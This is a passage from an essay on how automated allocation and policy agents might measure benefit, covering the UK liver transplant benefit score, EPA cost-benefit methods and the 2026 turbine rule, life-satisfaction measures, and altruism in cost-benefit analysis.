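With a ten-year limit, Freya would again score higher than the sicker George, by about 81 months to 76. The ranking also depends on how the score is defined. NHS Blood and Transplant's policy refers to expected survival, but the British Liver Trust explains the score as the difference in a patient's chances of being alive after five years. By that measure, Freya would still score slightly higher than the sicker George, at 0.78 to 0.71. Neither version counts survival beyond five years.

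Because the horizon is only 60 months, almost everyone who does well after surgery gets nearly the full 60 in the first half of the formula. Most comparisons therefore depend on the second half, so a scheme meant to reward benefit ranks patients much as a need-based one would.

### Early deaths and long waits

*Transplant benefit-based offering* also compares the scheme's first two years with the period before it. Deaths on the waiting list fell (p < 0.0001), survival from the day of joining the list rose (p = 0.005), and survival after a transplant was no worse.

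Later monitoring reports count patients who died waiting or came off the list because their condition had worsened. The three- and six-month figures below come from NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Forty-Eight Month Review*, and the one- and two-year figures come from the ninety-month review. The ranges cover patients who joined the list in different years.

| Time since joining the list | Before the scheme | Under the scheme |
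|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6% | 3–5% |
| 6 months | 8% | 4–9% |
| 1 year | 10–11% | 6–12% |
| 2 years | 12–14% | 9–14% |

The improvement is clearest in the first three months. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Forty-Two Month Review* found early gains in every group except people with liver cancer and people aged 26 to 39. After a year, some groups of patients did better than before the scheme and others slightly worse. A pandemic also disrupted transplants during this period, so comparing results before and after the scheme cannot show how much of any change the score caused.

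Younger patients also wait longer than older ones. Before 2018, people aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than people over 60, according to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*. The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that the gap later reached 156 days. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that difficult decisions have to be made and that the system is saving lives. In the scheme's favour, death rates also became more equal across ages.

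The charities quote a 2024 modelling study by Attia, Webb and colleagues, who found that the algorithm predicts more benefit for older patients. Some older patients who were not ill enough to qualify for the waiting list would score higher than many younger patients with severe disease. In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue that some younger patients seem unable to get a transplant however ill they are.

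The five-year limit cannot explain all of this. If Freya were as sick as the sicker George, she would score 44 months to his 39. The limit can shrink her advantage, but it cannot alone put her behind an older patient whose disease looks milder. That requires the model to predict that the older patient will die sooner without a transplant. The prediction may be correct, since older people are more likely to die in any given year, but it gives age a great deal of influence over who gets a liver.

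### When cancer lowered the score

In March 2023, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to *The Lancet* by Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023), drew attention to another problem. According to *From prediction to practice*, when a patient with chronic liver disease also developed liver cancer, the algorithm predicted that they would survive longer without a transplant, and so lowered their priority.

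Suppose Freya develops a tumour, and the model's prediction of her survival without a transplant rises from 22 months to 30. If its prediction of her survival with a transplant stays at 56 months, her score falls from 34 to 26, even though no doctor would conclude that the tumour had made her safer.

A likely explanation is that people who join the list because of cancer often have livers that still work fairly well, so they may survive longer on the list than people without cancer whose livers are failing. A model can describe this pattern accurately and still give wrong predictions about what happens when someone whose liver is already failing also develops cancer.

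Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, clinicians at hospitals in Leeds and London, defended the score in the same journal in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (2023). There are medical reasons to give some cancer patients lower priority, since their livers may be more stable and the cancer can return after a transplant. But a returning cancer should shorten predicted survival after a transplant, and the reported fault was in predicted survival without one. Stable livers can explain why cancer patients score lower as a group, but not why adding a tumour should lower the score of an otherwise identical patient.

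### Aim, measurement and prediction

If the service could predict every lifespan perfectly and counted every year, Freya would rank far above George. Young patients who lose livers to older ones therefore have no reason to object to maximising total survival, which would favour them if the service measured it fully. Other patients do have reason to object, because the service can pass over someone close to death who has little time to gain, and it gives no priority for years spent waiting. Older patients could also object that they would nearly always lose to younger ones. Ranking by need is closer to the maximin rule and helps the sickest, but it may produce fewer years of life in total.

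The five-year limit is a fault of measurement. The service wants to maximise years of life but counts only the first five, so five-year survival is a proxy. A longer horizon would bring the score closer to the aim, though predictions are less reliable for later years. I still expect even a rough estimate of those years to be better than counting them as zero, as the score does now.

The cancer result is a prediction error, and neither a longer horizon nor ranking by need would correct it. Ranking by need also relies on predicted survival without a transplant, so a model that overestimates this survival for a patient with a tumour would still place that patient too low on the list.

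Software can also fail even when the aim, the measure and the model are all sound. In September 2019, an untested change altered how many patients appeared in the rankings, and the service removed it eight days later.

### Counting the quality of life

Some patients are in no immediate danger of dying but suffer badly while they wait. One woman told the charities that constant itching had made sleep almost impossible and had taken over her life. A score that counts only survival gives no weight to relieving such suffering.

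Quality-adjusted life years would do so, because they weight each year by the patient's health on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a patient with severe itching can expect to live 57 of the next 60 months with a transplant and 45 without one. Her original score is the difference, only 12 months. If her health has a weight of 0.4 while she waits and 0.8 after a transplant, her gain is 57 × 0.8 − 45 × 0.4, or about 28 quality-adjusted months. With the same weights, George's original score rises only from 29 to 32, so her score is nearly as high as his. *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* found no organ allocation model that used this unit and called it a feasible area for research.

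The main objection to using quality-adjusted years is that disabled people's lives count for less. Suppose a transplant would give each of two patients four more years. One has a permanent disability unrelated to his liver, and his health is weighted at 0.6, compared with 0.8 for the other patient. His transplant is worth 2.4 quality-adjusted years and the other patient's is worth 3.2, so the other patient gets the liver. Critics add that the weights often come from people who have never had the disability and may think life with it is worse than it is.

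One possible fix is to count every added year as a full year, whoever lives it, and use the weights only for improvements during years the patient would have lived anyway. The two patients would then have equal claims, and relief from the itching would still count for the patient who has it.

### Changes up to 2026

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the model's estimates in October 2022. In May 2023 it stopped considering whether a patient was in hospital, although this factor had been statistically significant for patients without cancer. It also adjusted the algorithm for patients with liver cancer, but in April 2025 the charities were still asking whether the change had worked.

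Another change put patients with acute-on-chronic liver failure in a priority group that receives offers before the algorithm ranks the main list. In this condition, long-term liver disease suddenly causes organs to fail. The patients are often young adults. The British Liver Trust reports that 70% of them used to die within 28 days and that doctors rarely considered them for a transplant.

The service also began a full review. The charities asked it to explain the weights behind the score, include quality of life and place more emphasis on years of life gained beyond the first five. PSC Support's September 2025 response, *NLOS*, says the draft recommendations include an appeals process and a simpler score based on need, with measures of quality of life. Age would no longer enter the score as an unadjusted variable, and patients and doctors would have a tool for calculating scores. PSC Support,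 which represents people with a disease of the bile ducts, welcomed these proposals but was alarmed that changes agreed earlier had gone unimplemented for more than five years.

A score based on need would change the aim as well as the measurement. Freya might benefit because her age would count against her less directly, but the score would not include the 33 years she stands to gain. The draft therefore addresses the complaint about age without adopting the longer horizon the charities asked for.

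The policy that took effect in October 2025 still used the Transplant Benefit Score. That December, the service's medical director for transplantation announced that the committee had completed its review and that work would move on to implementation (Manas, 2025, *Medical Director Bulletin*).

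## Air pollution rules and the sum of benefits in money

An air pollution rule prevents deaths, asthma attacks and lost working days, but it costs power companies and their customers money. Months of survival, the unit of the liver score, cannot measure all of these effects, so a regulator who wants a single total needs another unit. The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long used dollars. It estimates what a rule's effects are worth to everyone affected and subtracts the costs. The resulting net benefit is the cost-benefit objective.

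In 2024 the agency lowered its annual limit on fine particles, or soot, from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9 (AP, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *US Will Stop Considering Pollution's Cost to Health* (2026) gives the agency's projections for 2032: 4,500 fewer early deaths, 290,000 fewer lost workdays and net benefits of up to $46 billion. Most of a total like this comes from the deaths avoided, so it depends heavily on the dollar value the agency gives each one.

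### Pricing a small risk

Economists price a change by willingness to pay, which includes anything a person would give for her neighbours' sake, or by willingness to accept, the least she would take to go without the change. Suppose Hana earns $100,000 a year and would give up half of any income for clean air. If she didn't have clean air, she would pay up to $50,000 a year to get it. If she already had it, she would want at least another $100,000 a year to give it up, because she would need twice the income to make up for the loss.

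Hana's income limits what she can pay for clean air but not what she can demand for giving it up, so willingness to pay and willingness to accept differ most when the stakes are large. Choosing between them means deciding whether she has a right to clean air. Bar-Gill, in *Willingness to Pay*, suggests that willingness to accept may suit policies that take away something people have, and expects it to depend less on wealth than willingness to pay does.

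To put a money value on preventing deaths, regulators use the value of a statistical life. Suppose a rule lowers the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people. It prevents one death a year on average, though nobody can say whose. If each person would pay $115 for the reduction, the group would pay $11.5 million, which is the value of one statistical life. It does not measure what anyone would pay to save a known person from certain death.

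The main evidence comes from wages. Researchers compare pay in jobs that differ in danger, adjusting statistically for skill, education and industry. If a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death pays $1,150 more a year, its workers accept the risk at a rate of $11.5 million per death. Other researchers ask people directly in surveys. Bar-Gill points out that wages reflect the worker who is only just willing to take the job. If such workers are poorer than average, the result is too low to be the population average.

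The federal government has no single official figure for the value of preventing a death. EPA's guidelines recommend $7.4 million in 2006 prices, which inflation alone raises to about $11.5 million in 2024 prices. The Department of Transportation uses $13.7 million for 2024. At $11.5 million each, preventing 4,500 deaths is worth about $52 billion, so the prevented deaths alone could produce a total as large as the one EPA projected for its soot limit.

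### Compensation that nobody has to pay

The people who breathe cleaner air are often not the people who pay for it. Economists justify adding their gains and losses with a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay the compensation. The test appealed to economists who distrusted comparisons of welfare between people, because it depends only on whether some set of payments could leave everyone better off.

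In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change and its reversal can both pass the same test. Suppose a clean-air rule closes Hana's plant and sends much of its business to Ivan, who does not care about air quality.

| | Air | Hana's income | Ivan's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | Dirty | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| With the rule | Clean | $10,000 | $80,000 |

If the government adopted the rule, Ivan could pay Hana $50,000. He would have $30,000, which is more than he started with. She would have $60,000 and clean air, which is as good for her as $120,000 and dirty air. Both would gain, so the rule passes the test.

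Suppose the government has adopted the rule and Ivan has paid nothing. Hana has $10,000 and clean air, which is as good for her as $20,000 without it. If the government repealed the rule, she could pay Ivan $65,000 out of her restored income. She would have $35,000 and he would have $85,000. Both would again be better off, so the repeal passes the test too.

Clean air costs the pair $30,000 of their joint income. Hana would pay that much when she is rich but cannot when she is poor, so the result depends on who has the money when the agent applies the test. An agent that reapplied the test every year would alternately adopt and repeal the rule.

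Actually paying the compensation prevents this. If Ivan had paid Hana the $50,000, she would need $120,000 to accept dirty air again, which is the pair's entire income without the rule. Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if reversing it would fail the test. In this example, neither adopting nor repealing the rule would then pass, so the agent would have to leave things as they were.

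### When dollars track utility

A defender of the money total could give up on hypothetical payments and argue that dollars are a good enough measure of welfare. For small changes, we can work out when that is true. If λᵢ is person i's marginal utility of money and bᵢ is the change's value to them in dollars, their utility changes by about λᵢbᵢ. The utilitarian sum therefore changes by

ΔW = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

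If everyone has the same marginal utility λ, W equals λB, where B is the money total, so the two totals rank every set of small changes identically. If λ differs at all between two people, some small change will raise one total and lower the other. For example, taking $1.00 from the person with the higher λ and giving $1.01 to the other raises B by $0.01, but it lowers W if the first person's λ is more than 1% higher.

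The formula can also be written with averages:

ΔW = (average λ) × B + n × (covariance of λ and b)

The covariance is positive when the benefits go mainly to people for whom money matters more, and zero when the benefits are unrelated to people's marginal utility. If it is zero for a policy, a money total can be accurate even in an unequal society. In the choice between the clinic and the road, benefits and marginal utility were closely related. If the people who breathe the most soot are poorer than average, adding up what people would pay for cleaner air underestimates the gain.

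Bar-Gill measures how large the error can be. He assumes that everyone has the same utility function for wealth, half of its natural logarithm, so utilities are comparable by assumption. Someone with wealth ω will then pay

m = ω × (1 − e^(−2Δu))

for a benefit that adds Δu to their utility. For small benefits this is close to 2ωΔu, so willingness to pay is roughly wealth multiplied by benefit. A regulator who sees only the amount cannot tell which of the two made it large.

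He applies this to Americans at the 60th and 40th percentiles of wealth, who had about $170,000 and $50,000. When the government pays for the policies, choosing by willingness to pay can favour the richer person even if a small benefit would help the poorer one 3.4 times as much. For very large benefits the ratio is about 17, because the poorer person runs out of money to offer. If people keep $13,500 for subsistence, someone with $50,000 can offer at most $36,500, however large the benefit. For people at the 70th and 30th percentiles, the ratio rises from about 15 for small benefits to about 200 for very large ones.

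Using the same average monetary value for everyone's benefit removes this error for benefits that everyone values alike. If one policy saves 1,000 rich people and another saves 2,000 poor people, a single value of a statistical life favours the second. Federal agencies mostly use a single value for deaths, but they are less consistent about time. The Department of Transportation assigns a higher value to an hour saved by air travellers than by bus passengers, because air travellers are richer.

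A single value works less well when the people who benefit also pay. Suppose the government requires a safety feature that raises the price of a cheap car. With the first pair's wealth and a small benefit, the average willingness to pay is 2.2 times what the poorer person would pay. A regulator who uses that average might force the poorer person to buy safety when they would rather spend the money on food or rent. Using each person's own willingness to pay avoids this mistake. Air pollution rules fall between the two cases, since many people who breathe cleaner air also pay part of the cost through their electricity bills.

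Bar-Gill adds that errors can compound, because a policy that makes rich people richer also raises how much they are willing to pay for the next policy, which makes that policy more likely to favour them too.

### Weights in the White House's guidance

Distributional weights are a direct way to correct the money total. The White House's Office of Management and Budget tells agencies how to analyse their rules in a document called Circular A-4. A revision in November 2023 allowed them to weight benefits and costs by income, using the formula

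weight = (income ÷ median income)^(−1.4)

The exponent is the elasticity of marginal utility, written η in the clinic and road example. At 1.4, a person on half the median income gets a weight of 2^1.4, or about 2.64. Logarithmic utility has an elasticity of 1 and gives smaller differences in weight.

| Income relative to the median | Weight if η = 1 | Weight if η = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 4 | 7.0 |
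| One half | 2 | 2.6 |
| Equal | 1 | 1 |
| Double | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Ten times | 0.1 | 0.04 |

Combining these weights with a single value of a statistical life adjusts for income twice. Suppose people's willingness to pay for safety is proportional to their income. Someone on half the median income would then pay half as much as someone on the median, and a logarithmic weight would double that amount, making the two equal. Using a single value therefore already has the same effect on deaths as logarithmic weights would, while costs still count dollar for dollar. Also multiplying that value by 2.6 would value the poorer person's life at 2.6 times the life of someone on the median income.

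In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version, which EPA (2026) follows in its analysis of a rule for gas turbines.

The main economic argument against weights is that taxes can redistribute more cheaply. Suppose one rule is worth $100 million to a rich group, another is worth $50 million to a poor group, and the groups' weights are 1 and 2.6. The weighted totals are $100 million and $130 million, so the agent chooses the rule that benefits the poor. But the government could choose the rule that benefits the rich, tax them $60 million and give it to the poor. The rich would then be $40 million better off and the poor $60 million, so both groups would do better than under the agent's choice.

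Taxes discourage some work, so part of the money may be lost in the transfer. In this example, a suitable tax still leaves both groups better off as long as less than half is lost. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that redistribution through rules also discourages work. If earning more means getting less favourable rules, people have the same reason to earn less as they would under a tax, and the rules are also worse.

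Large weights make this objection stronger. With an elasticity of 1.4, a dollar for someone on half the median income counts as much as $66 for someone on ten times the median. An agent using these weights could approve a rule that takes $60 from the richer person to deliver $1 to the poorer one. A tax could very likely deliver that dollar while taking less from the richer person.

But the argument depends on a tax that the legislature may never pass. The EPA has no power to tax the winners and pay the losers, and most AI agents would have none either. Zachary Liscow argued in 2018 that policies chosen by unweighted totals tend to favour the rich, and that taxes often fail to make up for it. A later payment also cannot compensate someone killed by pollution.

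The reply seems right for an agent that cannot count on the tax system, but it does not justify every weight in the table. If a government actually moves money to poorer people at a cost of $2 for each dollar delivered, an agent has little reason to accept a rule that costs $60 for each dollar delivered. The weights should depend partly on what the government does, which a formula based on income alone leaves out.

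### The turbine rule of January 2026

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It made the change in a rule for new combustion turbines, most of which burn natural gas. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants. The rule tightened the limits for some turbines and loosened them for large, efficient models that run no more than 45% of the time.

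The agency still counted industry's costs and savings in dollars. The dollar figures below cover turbines built up to 2032, at a 3% discount rate. The last line is the sum of the yearly emission changes EPA projects over the same period.

| Effect | If two efficient turbines are built every five years | If four are built |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the tighter limits | $19.4 million | $19.4 million |
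| Savings from the looser limits | $53.2 million | $106.4 million |
| Net saving | $33.8 million | $87.0 million |
| Change in nitrogen oxides | 765 tons less | 220 tons more |

Four of these turbines are better than two on the money figures alone. The net saving rises by $53 million, but this total puts no dollar value on the extra 985 tons of pollution. The analysis describes the health effects of ozone and fine particles, including asthma attacks and premature death, only in words. The comparison also covers different periods, because the savings include fuel over each turbine's 30-year life while the emission figures stop in 2032.

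EPA defends the change by saying that its earlier estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision". It is unsure how much harm pollution does at low concentrations, whether there is a safe level, and how to value deaths. It also criticises its shortcut of multiplying each ton of pollution by a national average benefit, since the harm depends on the weather, local air chemistry and how many people live nearby. It plans to leave out the dollar values until it has more confidence in its models, and to investigate whether to treat harm above its air-quality standards separately from harm below them.

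Some of these doubts are reasonable, especially about the national average, but they are reasons to publish a wide range, as the agency did for costs. It did not know how many efficient turbines companies would build, so it assumed two to four. For smaller turbines, it lacked data on the controls they would probably use, so it substituted the cost of a different technology, which it admits probably made the estimated costs too high. Joseph Goffman, who ran EPA's air office under President Biden, makes the point about ranges in Hirji's article *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*.

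"Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing the human health impact," an EPA spokeswoman said in the Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings* (2026). But Richard Revesz, a specialist in environmental law, argues in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that benefits are easier to ignore when only the costs have a dollar figure. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* also objects that the analysis focuses only on industry's costs.

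A program that maximises the dollar total would ignore the health benefits, because effects without a price add nothing to the sum. Leaving the price out therefore has the same result as estimating it at exactly zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

If none of the available estimates seems reliable, an agent can still calculate how large the missing effect would have to be to change the decision. At $11.5 million per statistical life, three additional deaths would outweigh a saving of $33.8 million, and eight would outweigh $87.0 million. Someone then only has to judge whether the rule is likely to cause that many deaths. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 recommends this kind of calculation when important effects have no dollar value.

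The turbine rule may do little harm compared with the standards it replaced, since emissions could even fall. The larger loss may be the stricter rule the agency could have adopted. According to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, the agency's 2024 proposal for the same kind of turbine was estimated to bring up to $670 million in long-term health benefits.

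### Later rules and the courts

EPA again left health benefits out of the dollar total when it repealed its 2024 limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants. National Law Review's *The EPA’s MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026) reports that environmental groups and a coalition of states challenged the repeal in March 2026. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency entirely failed to consider an important part of the problem. The challengers may argue that EPA failed in this way by ignoring benefits it had established tools for measuring.

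They may not succeed. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that EPA had to consider costs before regulating these pollutants, but it did not prescribe a method for weighing them against benefits. Jeff Holmstead, who works at the law firm Bracewell and led EPA's air office under President George W. Bush, told NPR that courts had not settled how the agency should do this (Bracewell, 2026).

The 2024 soot limit has a different objective. The Clean Air Act requires national air-quality standards to protect public health with a margin of safety, and the Supreme Court held in 2001 that the Act does not allow EPA to consider costs when setting them. The Trump administration nevertheless asked an appeals court to cancel the limit, arguing in part that the agency had not considered costs. The court refused in June 2026, Shepardson and Volcovici report in *U.S. court rejects EPA bid to ease regulations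 for coal-fired power plants*. An AI agent working for EPA would therefore need different objectives for setting the national standard and for the turbine rule.

In September 2026 EPA also repealed its greenhouse gas standards for power plants, which would have reduced soot and ozone too. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the lost health benefits are worth more than twice what EPA expects the repeal to save. Resources for the Future also projects 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050 from this repeal together with completed and proposed rollbacks of vehicle standards. These figures come from models and have the uncertainties that EPA objects to. Still, the health estimate would have to be more than double the true value for the power-plant repeal to have a net benefit on health and costs alone.

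### Points of life satisfaction

Some economists would measure benefits in life satisfaction instead of dollars. People answer the survey question "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" on a scale from 0 to 10. An increase of one point for one person for one year is a WELLBY, short for well-being-adjusted life year. A rule that raises 1,000 people's satisfaction by half a point for a year produces 500 WELLBYs, whether those people are rich or poor.

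The calculation still has to include costs. In 2021 guidance, the British Treasury suggested valuing a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, so those 500 are worth £6.5 million. This value is the same for everyone, so richer people's benefits do not count for more merely because they can pay more. However, the costs are still counted in ordinary pounds, and a pound matters more to some of the people who pay them than to others.

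Average life satisfaction covers only the people who are alive to answer, so it can rise if pollution kills people who were less satisfied than average. A total of WELLBYs avoids this by counting the years of life lost, but it needs a level of satisfaction that counts as no better than being dead. An extra year of life at a satisfaction of 7 is worth 7 WELLBYs if that level is 0, but only 5 if it is 2. A higher level therefore makes preventing deaths less valuable compared with making life better for the living.

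The scale also raises the old problem of comparing people, since one person's 6 may be another's 8. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this problem by asking 300 people in the United Kingdom to rate five imaginary lives. The descriptions covered work, relationships and physical fitness, and ranged from a person who loved everything about their life to one who was lonely and too ill to work. The ratings showed how each participant used the scale.

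The participants also chose between certain and risky outcomes. Some participants did this before they rated the lives and others afterwards. In the personal questions, they could accept a particular life or take a medical gamble that might lead to a better life, a worse one or death. In the questions about society, they chose between distributions of life satisfaction without knowing which position they would have.

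Most participants preferred to avoid risk, and they were more averse to inequality in society than to personal risk. Neither aversion was related to their politics. Someone with such preferences might choose a society where everyone has 6 points over one where half have 4 and half have 8, although the average is the same. The choices were hypothetical and the sample was small, but the results count against simply adding up the points.

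Cooper and colleagues stress that people may treat the steps on the scale as equal in size without valuing each step equally. Suppose an agent applies a prioritarian rule by adding up the square roots of the scores. Raising someone from 3 to 4 then adds 0.27, while raising someone from 8 to 9 adds 0.17, so the less satisfied person's point counts about 1.6 times as much. The agent no longer needs to know anyone's income to give priority to people who are badly off, but somebody still has to choose the function that determines how much priority they get.

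## A community whose members care about one another

Concern for neighbours can account for a large part of what people would pay for cleaner air. *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom, 2004) describes a study by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest, who asked people in Greensboro, North Carolina, what they would pay to reduce a particular hazard. On average, respondents would pay about five times as much to reduce it for everyone in the state as for themselves alone. If an agent adds such amounts to its total, far more projects will pass.

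### A handrail for two neighbours

June and Karl share a flight of steps. A handrail would cost $100, which they would split equally, and would be worth $40 to each of them. They are fond of each other, so each also values the other's benefit at half its worth, or $20. Their agent asks each what the handrail is worth, counting both people's use of it. Each answers $60, for a total of $120, so the agent buys it.

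June has now paid $50 for something worth $40 to her, so she has lost $10. Karl has also lost $10, and she minds half of his loss, which brings her total loss to $15. His total loss is also $15.

The agent counted June's sympathy for Karl's benefit but left out her sympathy for his having to pay. If the handrail costs c, each neighbour's full gain is

(40 − c/2) + ½ × (40 − c/2) = 1.5 × (40 − c/2)

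This is positive only when c is below $80, the total of their private values. Caring about each other increases the size of the gain or loss from a purchase, but it cannot turn a loss into a gain.

Bergstrom's example is a couple deciding whether to rent a larger flat. He suggests asking each of them how much they would pay for their own benefit alone. He also describes a proposal by Per-Olov Johansson to have people assume that every other person will pay exactly what the project is worth to that person. Nobody else then gains or loses, so sympathy doesn't change how much people say they would pay.

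Real surveys are often less careful. A typical question is how much a household would pay for a programme that increases the number of whooping cranes by 10%. Some people may imagine that the cranes depend on their donation alone, and others may imagine a tax that everyone pays. Bergstrom thinks cost-benefit analysis needs the answer about the tax, but he expects generous people to name a larger sum if they imagine the donation.

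### When private values are enough

In Bergstrom's model, person i has a private utility vᵢ(xᵢ, y), which depends on their own consumption xᵢ and on the public goods y that everyone shares. Their overall preferences follow a second utility function:

Uᵢ = Uᵢ(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ)

Uᵢ rises with the person's private utility and never falls when someone else's rises. Economists call this pure altruism. June wants Karl to do well by his own standards, so if he prefers $50 to a handrail, she prefers that he get the $50.

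A project's private value to someone is the payment for it that would leave their private utility unchanged. If the private values add up to more than the cost, the agent can charge everyone a little less than their private value. Everyone's private utility then rises, and so does their overall utility.

The agent still has to divide the cost suitably. If the handrail cost $70 and June had to pay $60 of it, she would lose $20 and Karl would gain $30. His gain is worth only $15 to her, so she would be worse off overall. Bergstrom therefore treats the private total as a first step, followed by a study of who would gain and lose under each way of paying.

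A project can also fail this test and still be good for everyone. Suppose June has $5,000, her utility is the logarithm of her money, and she would give up at most $4,000 for a course of 100 physiotherapy sessions that costs $6,000. Karl is rich and gets no private benefit from the course, but he cares about June just enough that another dollar for her is worth a dollar to him. The course would add ln(5,000) − ln(1,000) = 1.61 to her utility. Another dollar would add about 1/5,000, so the course is worth about $8,000 to Karl. The private total is only $4,000, because June would run out of money if she paid much more, but both are better off if Karl pays the full $6,000.

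Bergstrom's main theorem concerns small changes, which avoid this problem. If people's private values for a small increase in a public good add up to less than its cost, no increase of any size can make everyone better off, even when the agent counts their altruism. The theorem doesn't rule out sessions for June. If every session helps equally, she would pay about $80 for the first one, which costs $60, so private values alone justify buying some sessions.

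The theorem requires pure altruism and some technical conditions, chiefly that people prefer a mixture of two equally good situations to either one alone, and that each extra unit of a good takes at least as many resources to produce as the last. It also requires that gifts of money alone could not make everyone better off. Without this condition, a wasteful project could make everyone better off. For example, if Karl would gladly spend $60 to get $50 to June, then taking $60 from him, giving her $50 and burning $10 is better for both of them than doing nothing.

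The proof is by contradiction. If a small increase in the public good is worth less than it costs, a small cut can benefit everyone. Suppose some increase could also benefit everyone. Then, under the technical conditions, a suitable mixture of the cut and the increase would leave the amount of the public good unchanged and still make everyone better off. But that mixture only transfers money between members, and the last condition rules out transfers that benefit everyone.

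### Caring about safety, or about money

People are not always pure altruists. June may want Karl to be safe even if he would rather keep his money, which economists call paternalistic altruism. *Altruism in cost-benefit analysis* (Johansson, 1992) derives separate rules for different kinds of concern, and the handrail example shows why they are needed.

Suppose each neighbour cares about the other's safety but not about the other's bill. At a price of $100, each gains $40 + $20 − $50 = $10, so both want the handrail and $120 was the right total. If they instead care about each other's money but not safety, each loses $35.

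| What each values in the other's life | Highest price at which both want the handrail |
|---|---|
| Safety and money, as the other person values them | $80 |
| Safety only | $120 |
| Money only | $53 |

The same difference affects the value of a statistical life. Jones-Lee (1992), in *Paternalistic Altruism and the Value of Statistical Life*, extends the theory to many degrees and types of concern. Long, in *Estimating an Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life*, concludes that the usual figure is too low if people care mainly about each other's safety and too high if they care mainly about each other's wealth. *The Value of Human Life* criticises government agencies for ignoring what people would pay to reduce risks to others.

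Whether an agent should count paternalistic concern depends on whether the agent serves people's preferences or their welfare. Two neighbours who care about each other's safety both want the handrail at $100, even though each pays $10 more than it is worth to them privately. If both know the price and agree, refusing would not obviously protect anyone. The case for buying it is much weaker if only June is concerned and the agent bills Karl for safety that he does not think is worth the money.

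### Concern and feeling

Double counting can also distort a sum of utilities. Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, gives an example with two people, whom we can again call June and Karl. June cares only about her own welfare, while Karl's preferences give her welfare half the weight of his own.

| | June's welfare | Karl's welfare | Total welfare | Karl's utility | Total utility |
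|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 2 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Option Y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 11 |

Adding welfare favours X, but adding utilities favours Y because it counts June's welfare one and a half times. Ng thinks X is clearly better. The worse-off person has 2 in either option, and the better-off person has 7 in X and 6 in Y. In a larger group, this double counting gives more weight to the welfare of popular people. If ten residents each give June's welfare a weight of 0.1 and nobody cares about her neighbour Lev, her welfare counts twice as much as his.

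Ng would leave out pure concern but count the feelings that other people's lives cause. If Karl is miserable because June is ill, his misery is part of his own welfare. Ng imagines drawing lots to decide which of two people will die. One has no close friends, and the other has many relatives who love her. Most people would hope that the second survives, because her death would cause more suffering, and counting that suffering is not double counting. Lev might still object that being alone again puts him at a disadvantage, though this time the reason is other people's actual grief.

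Ng imagines a choice between two buttons to show that concern can exist without any feeling. One gives you a blissful life and sends everyone else to hell. The other gives you a very slightly less blissful life and everyone else a pleasant one. You will remember nothing afterwards, so you will feel neither guilt nor pride. Ng expects most people to press the second button, although it leaves them with slightly less welfare.

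The pleasure of giving is a feeling, so on Ng's view it counts. Bergstrom reports that when researchers asked people why they would pay to restore wildlife, about 40% said they wanted to do their fair share, and others mentioned the pleasure of having contributed to a good cause. If contributing to the handrail gave each neighbour $15 worth of pleasure, each would get $55 worth of benefit for their $50. But the pleasure may depend on choosing to give, and may disappear if the agent sends a bill instead. And if June would enjoy giving to a food bank just as much, her pleasure is no reason to prefer the handrail.

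### Choosing from behind a veil

Ignoring concern for others also means ignoring people's views about who should benefit. *Citizen Preferences and BCA* proposes including those views by having people value a project, together with the taxes that pay for it, from behind a veil of ignorance. Like the observer in Harsanyi's other argument, they imagine having an equal chance of being anyone in the group.

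Suppose the person in position p gets a benefit xₚ and pays a share tₚ of the cost. Everyone else gives that person's benefit a weight αₚ and their money a weight βₚ. The highest total cost that someone behind the veil would accept is

C = Σ(1 + (n − 1)αₚ)xₚ ÷ Σ(1 + (n − 1)βₚ)tₚ

For the handrail, this gives $80 with pure altruism, $120 when the neighbours care only about safety and $53 when they care only about money.

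Without the veil, people's valuations depend on who pays the tax, even if they take everyone's bill into account. Each person's valuation is the highest total cost they would accept multiplied by their tax share, so richer people's views count for more. In the paper's simulation, three pure altruists give each other a weight of 0.2 and pay 20%, 30% and 50% of the cost of a project, with the richest paying most. The project brings them £600 of benefits in total. Their valuations add up to £558 if the poorest person gets £300 and the richest £100, but £602 if those two benefits are swapped. Behind the veil, everyone's view has equal weight and both versions are worth £600.

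The method can also account for concern for the poor. If people give a weight of 0.2 to the poorest person and none to anyone else, the formula values the version that favours the poorest at £667 and the other at £593. If each version costs £600, an agent using the formula would accept only the first. The private total is £600 for both, so it does not distinguish between them.

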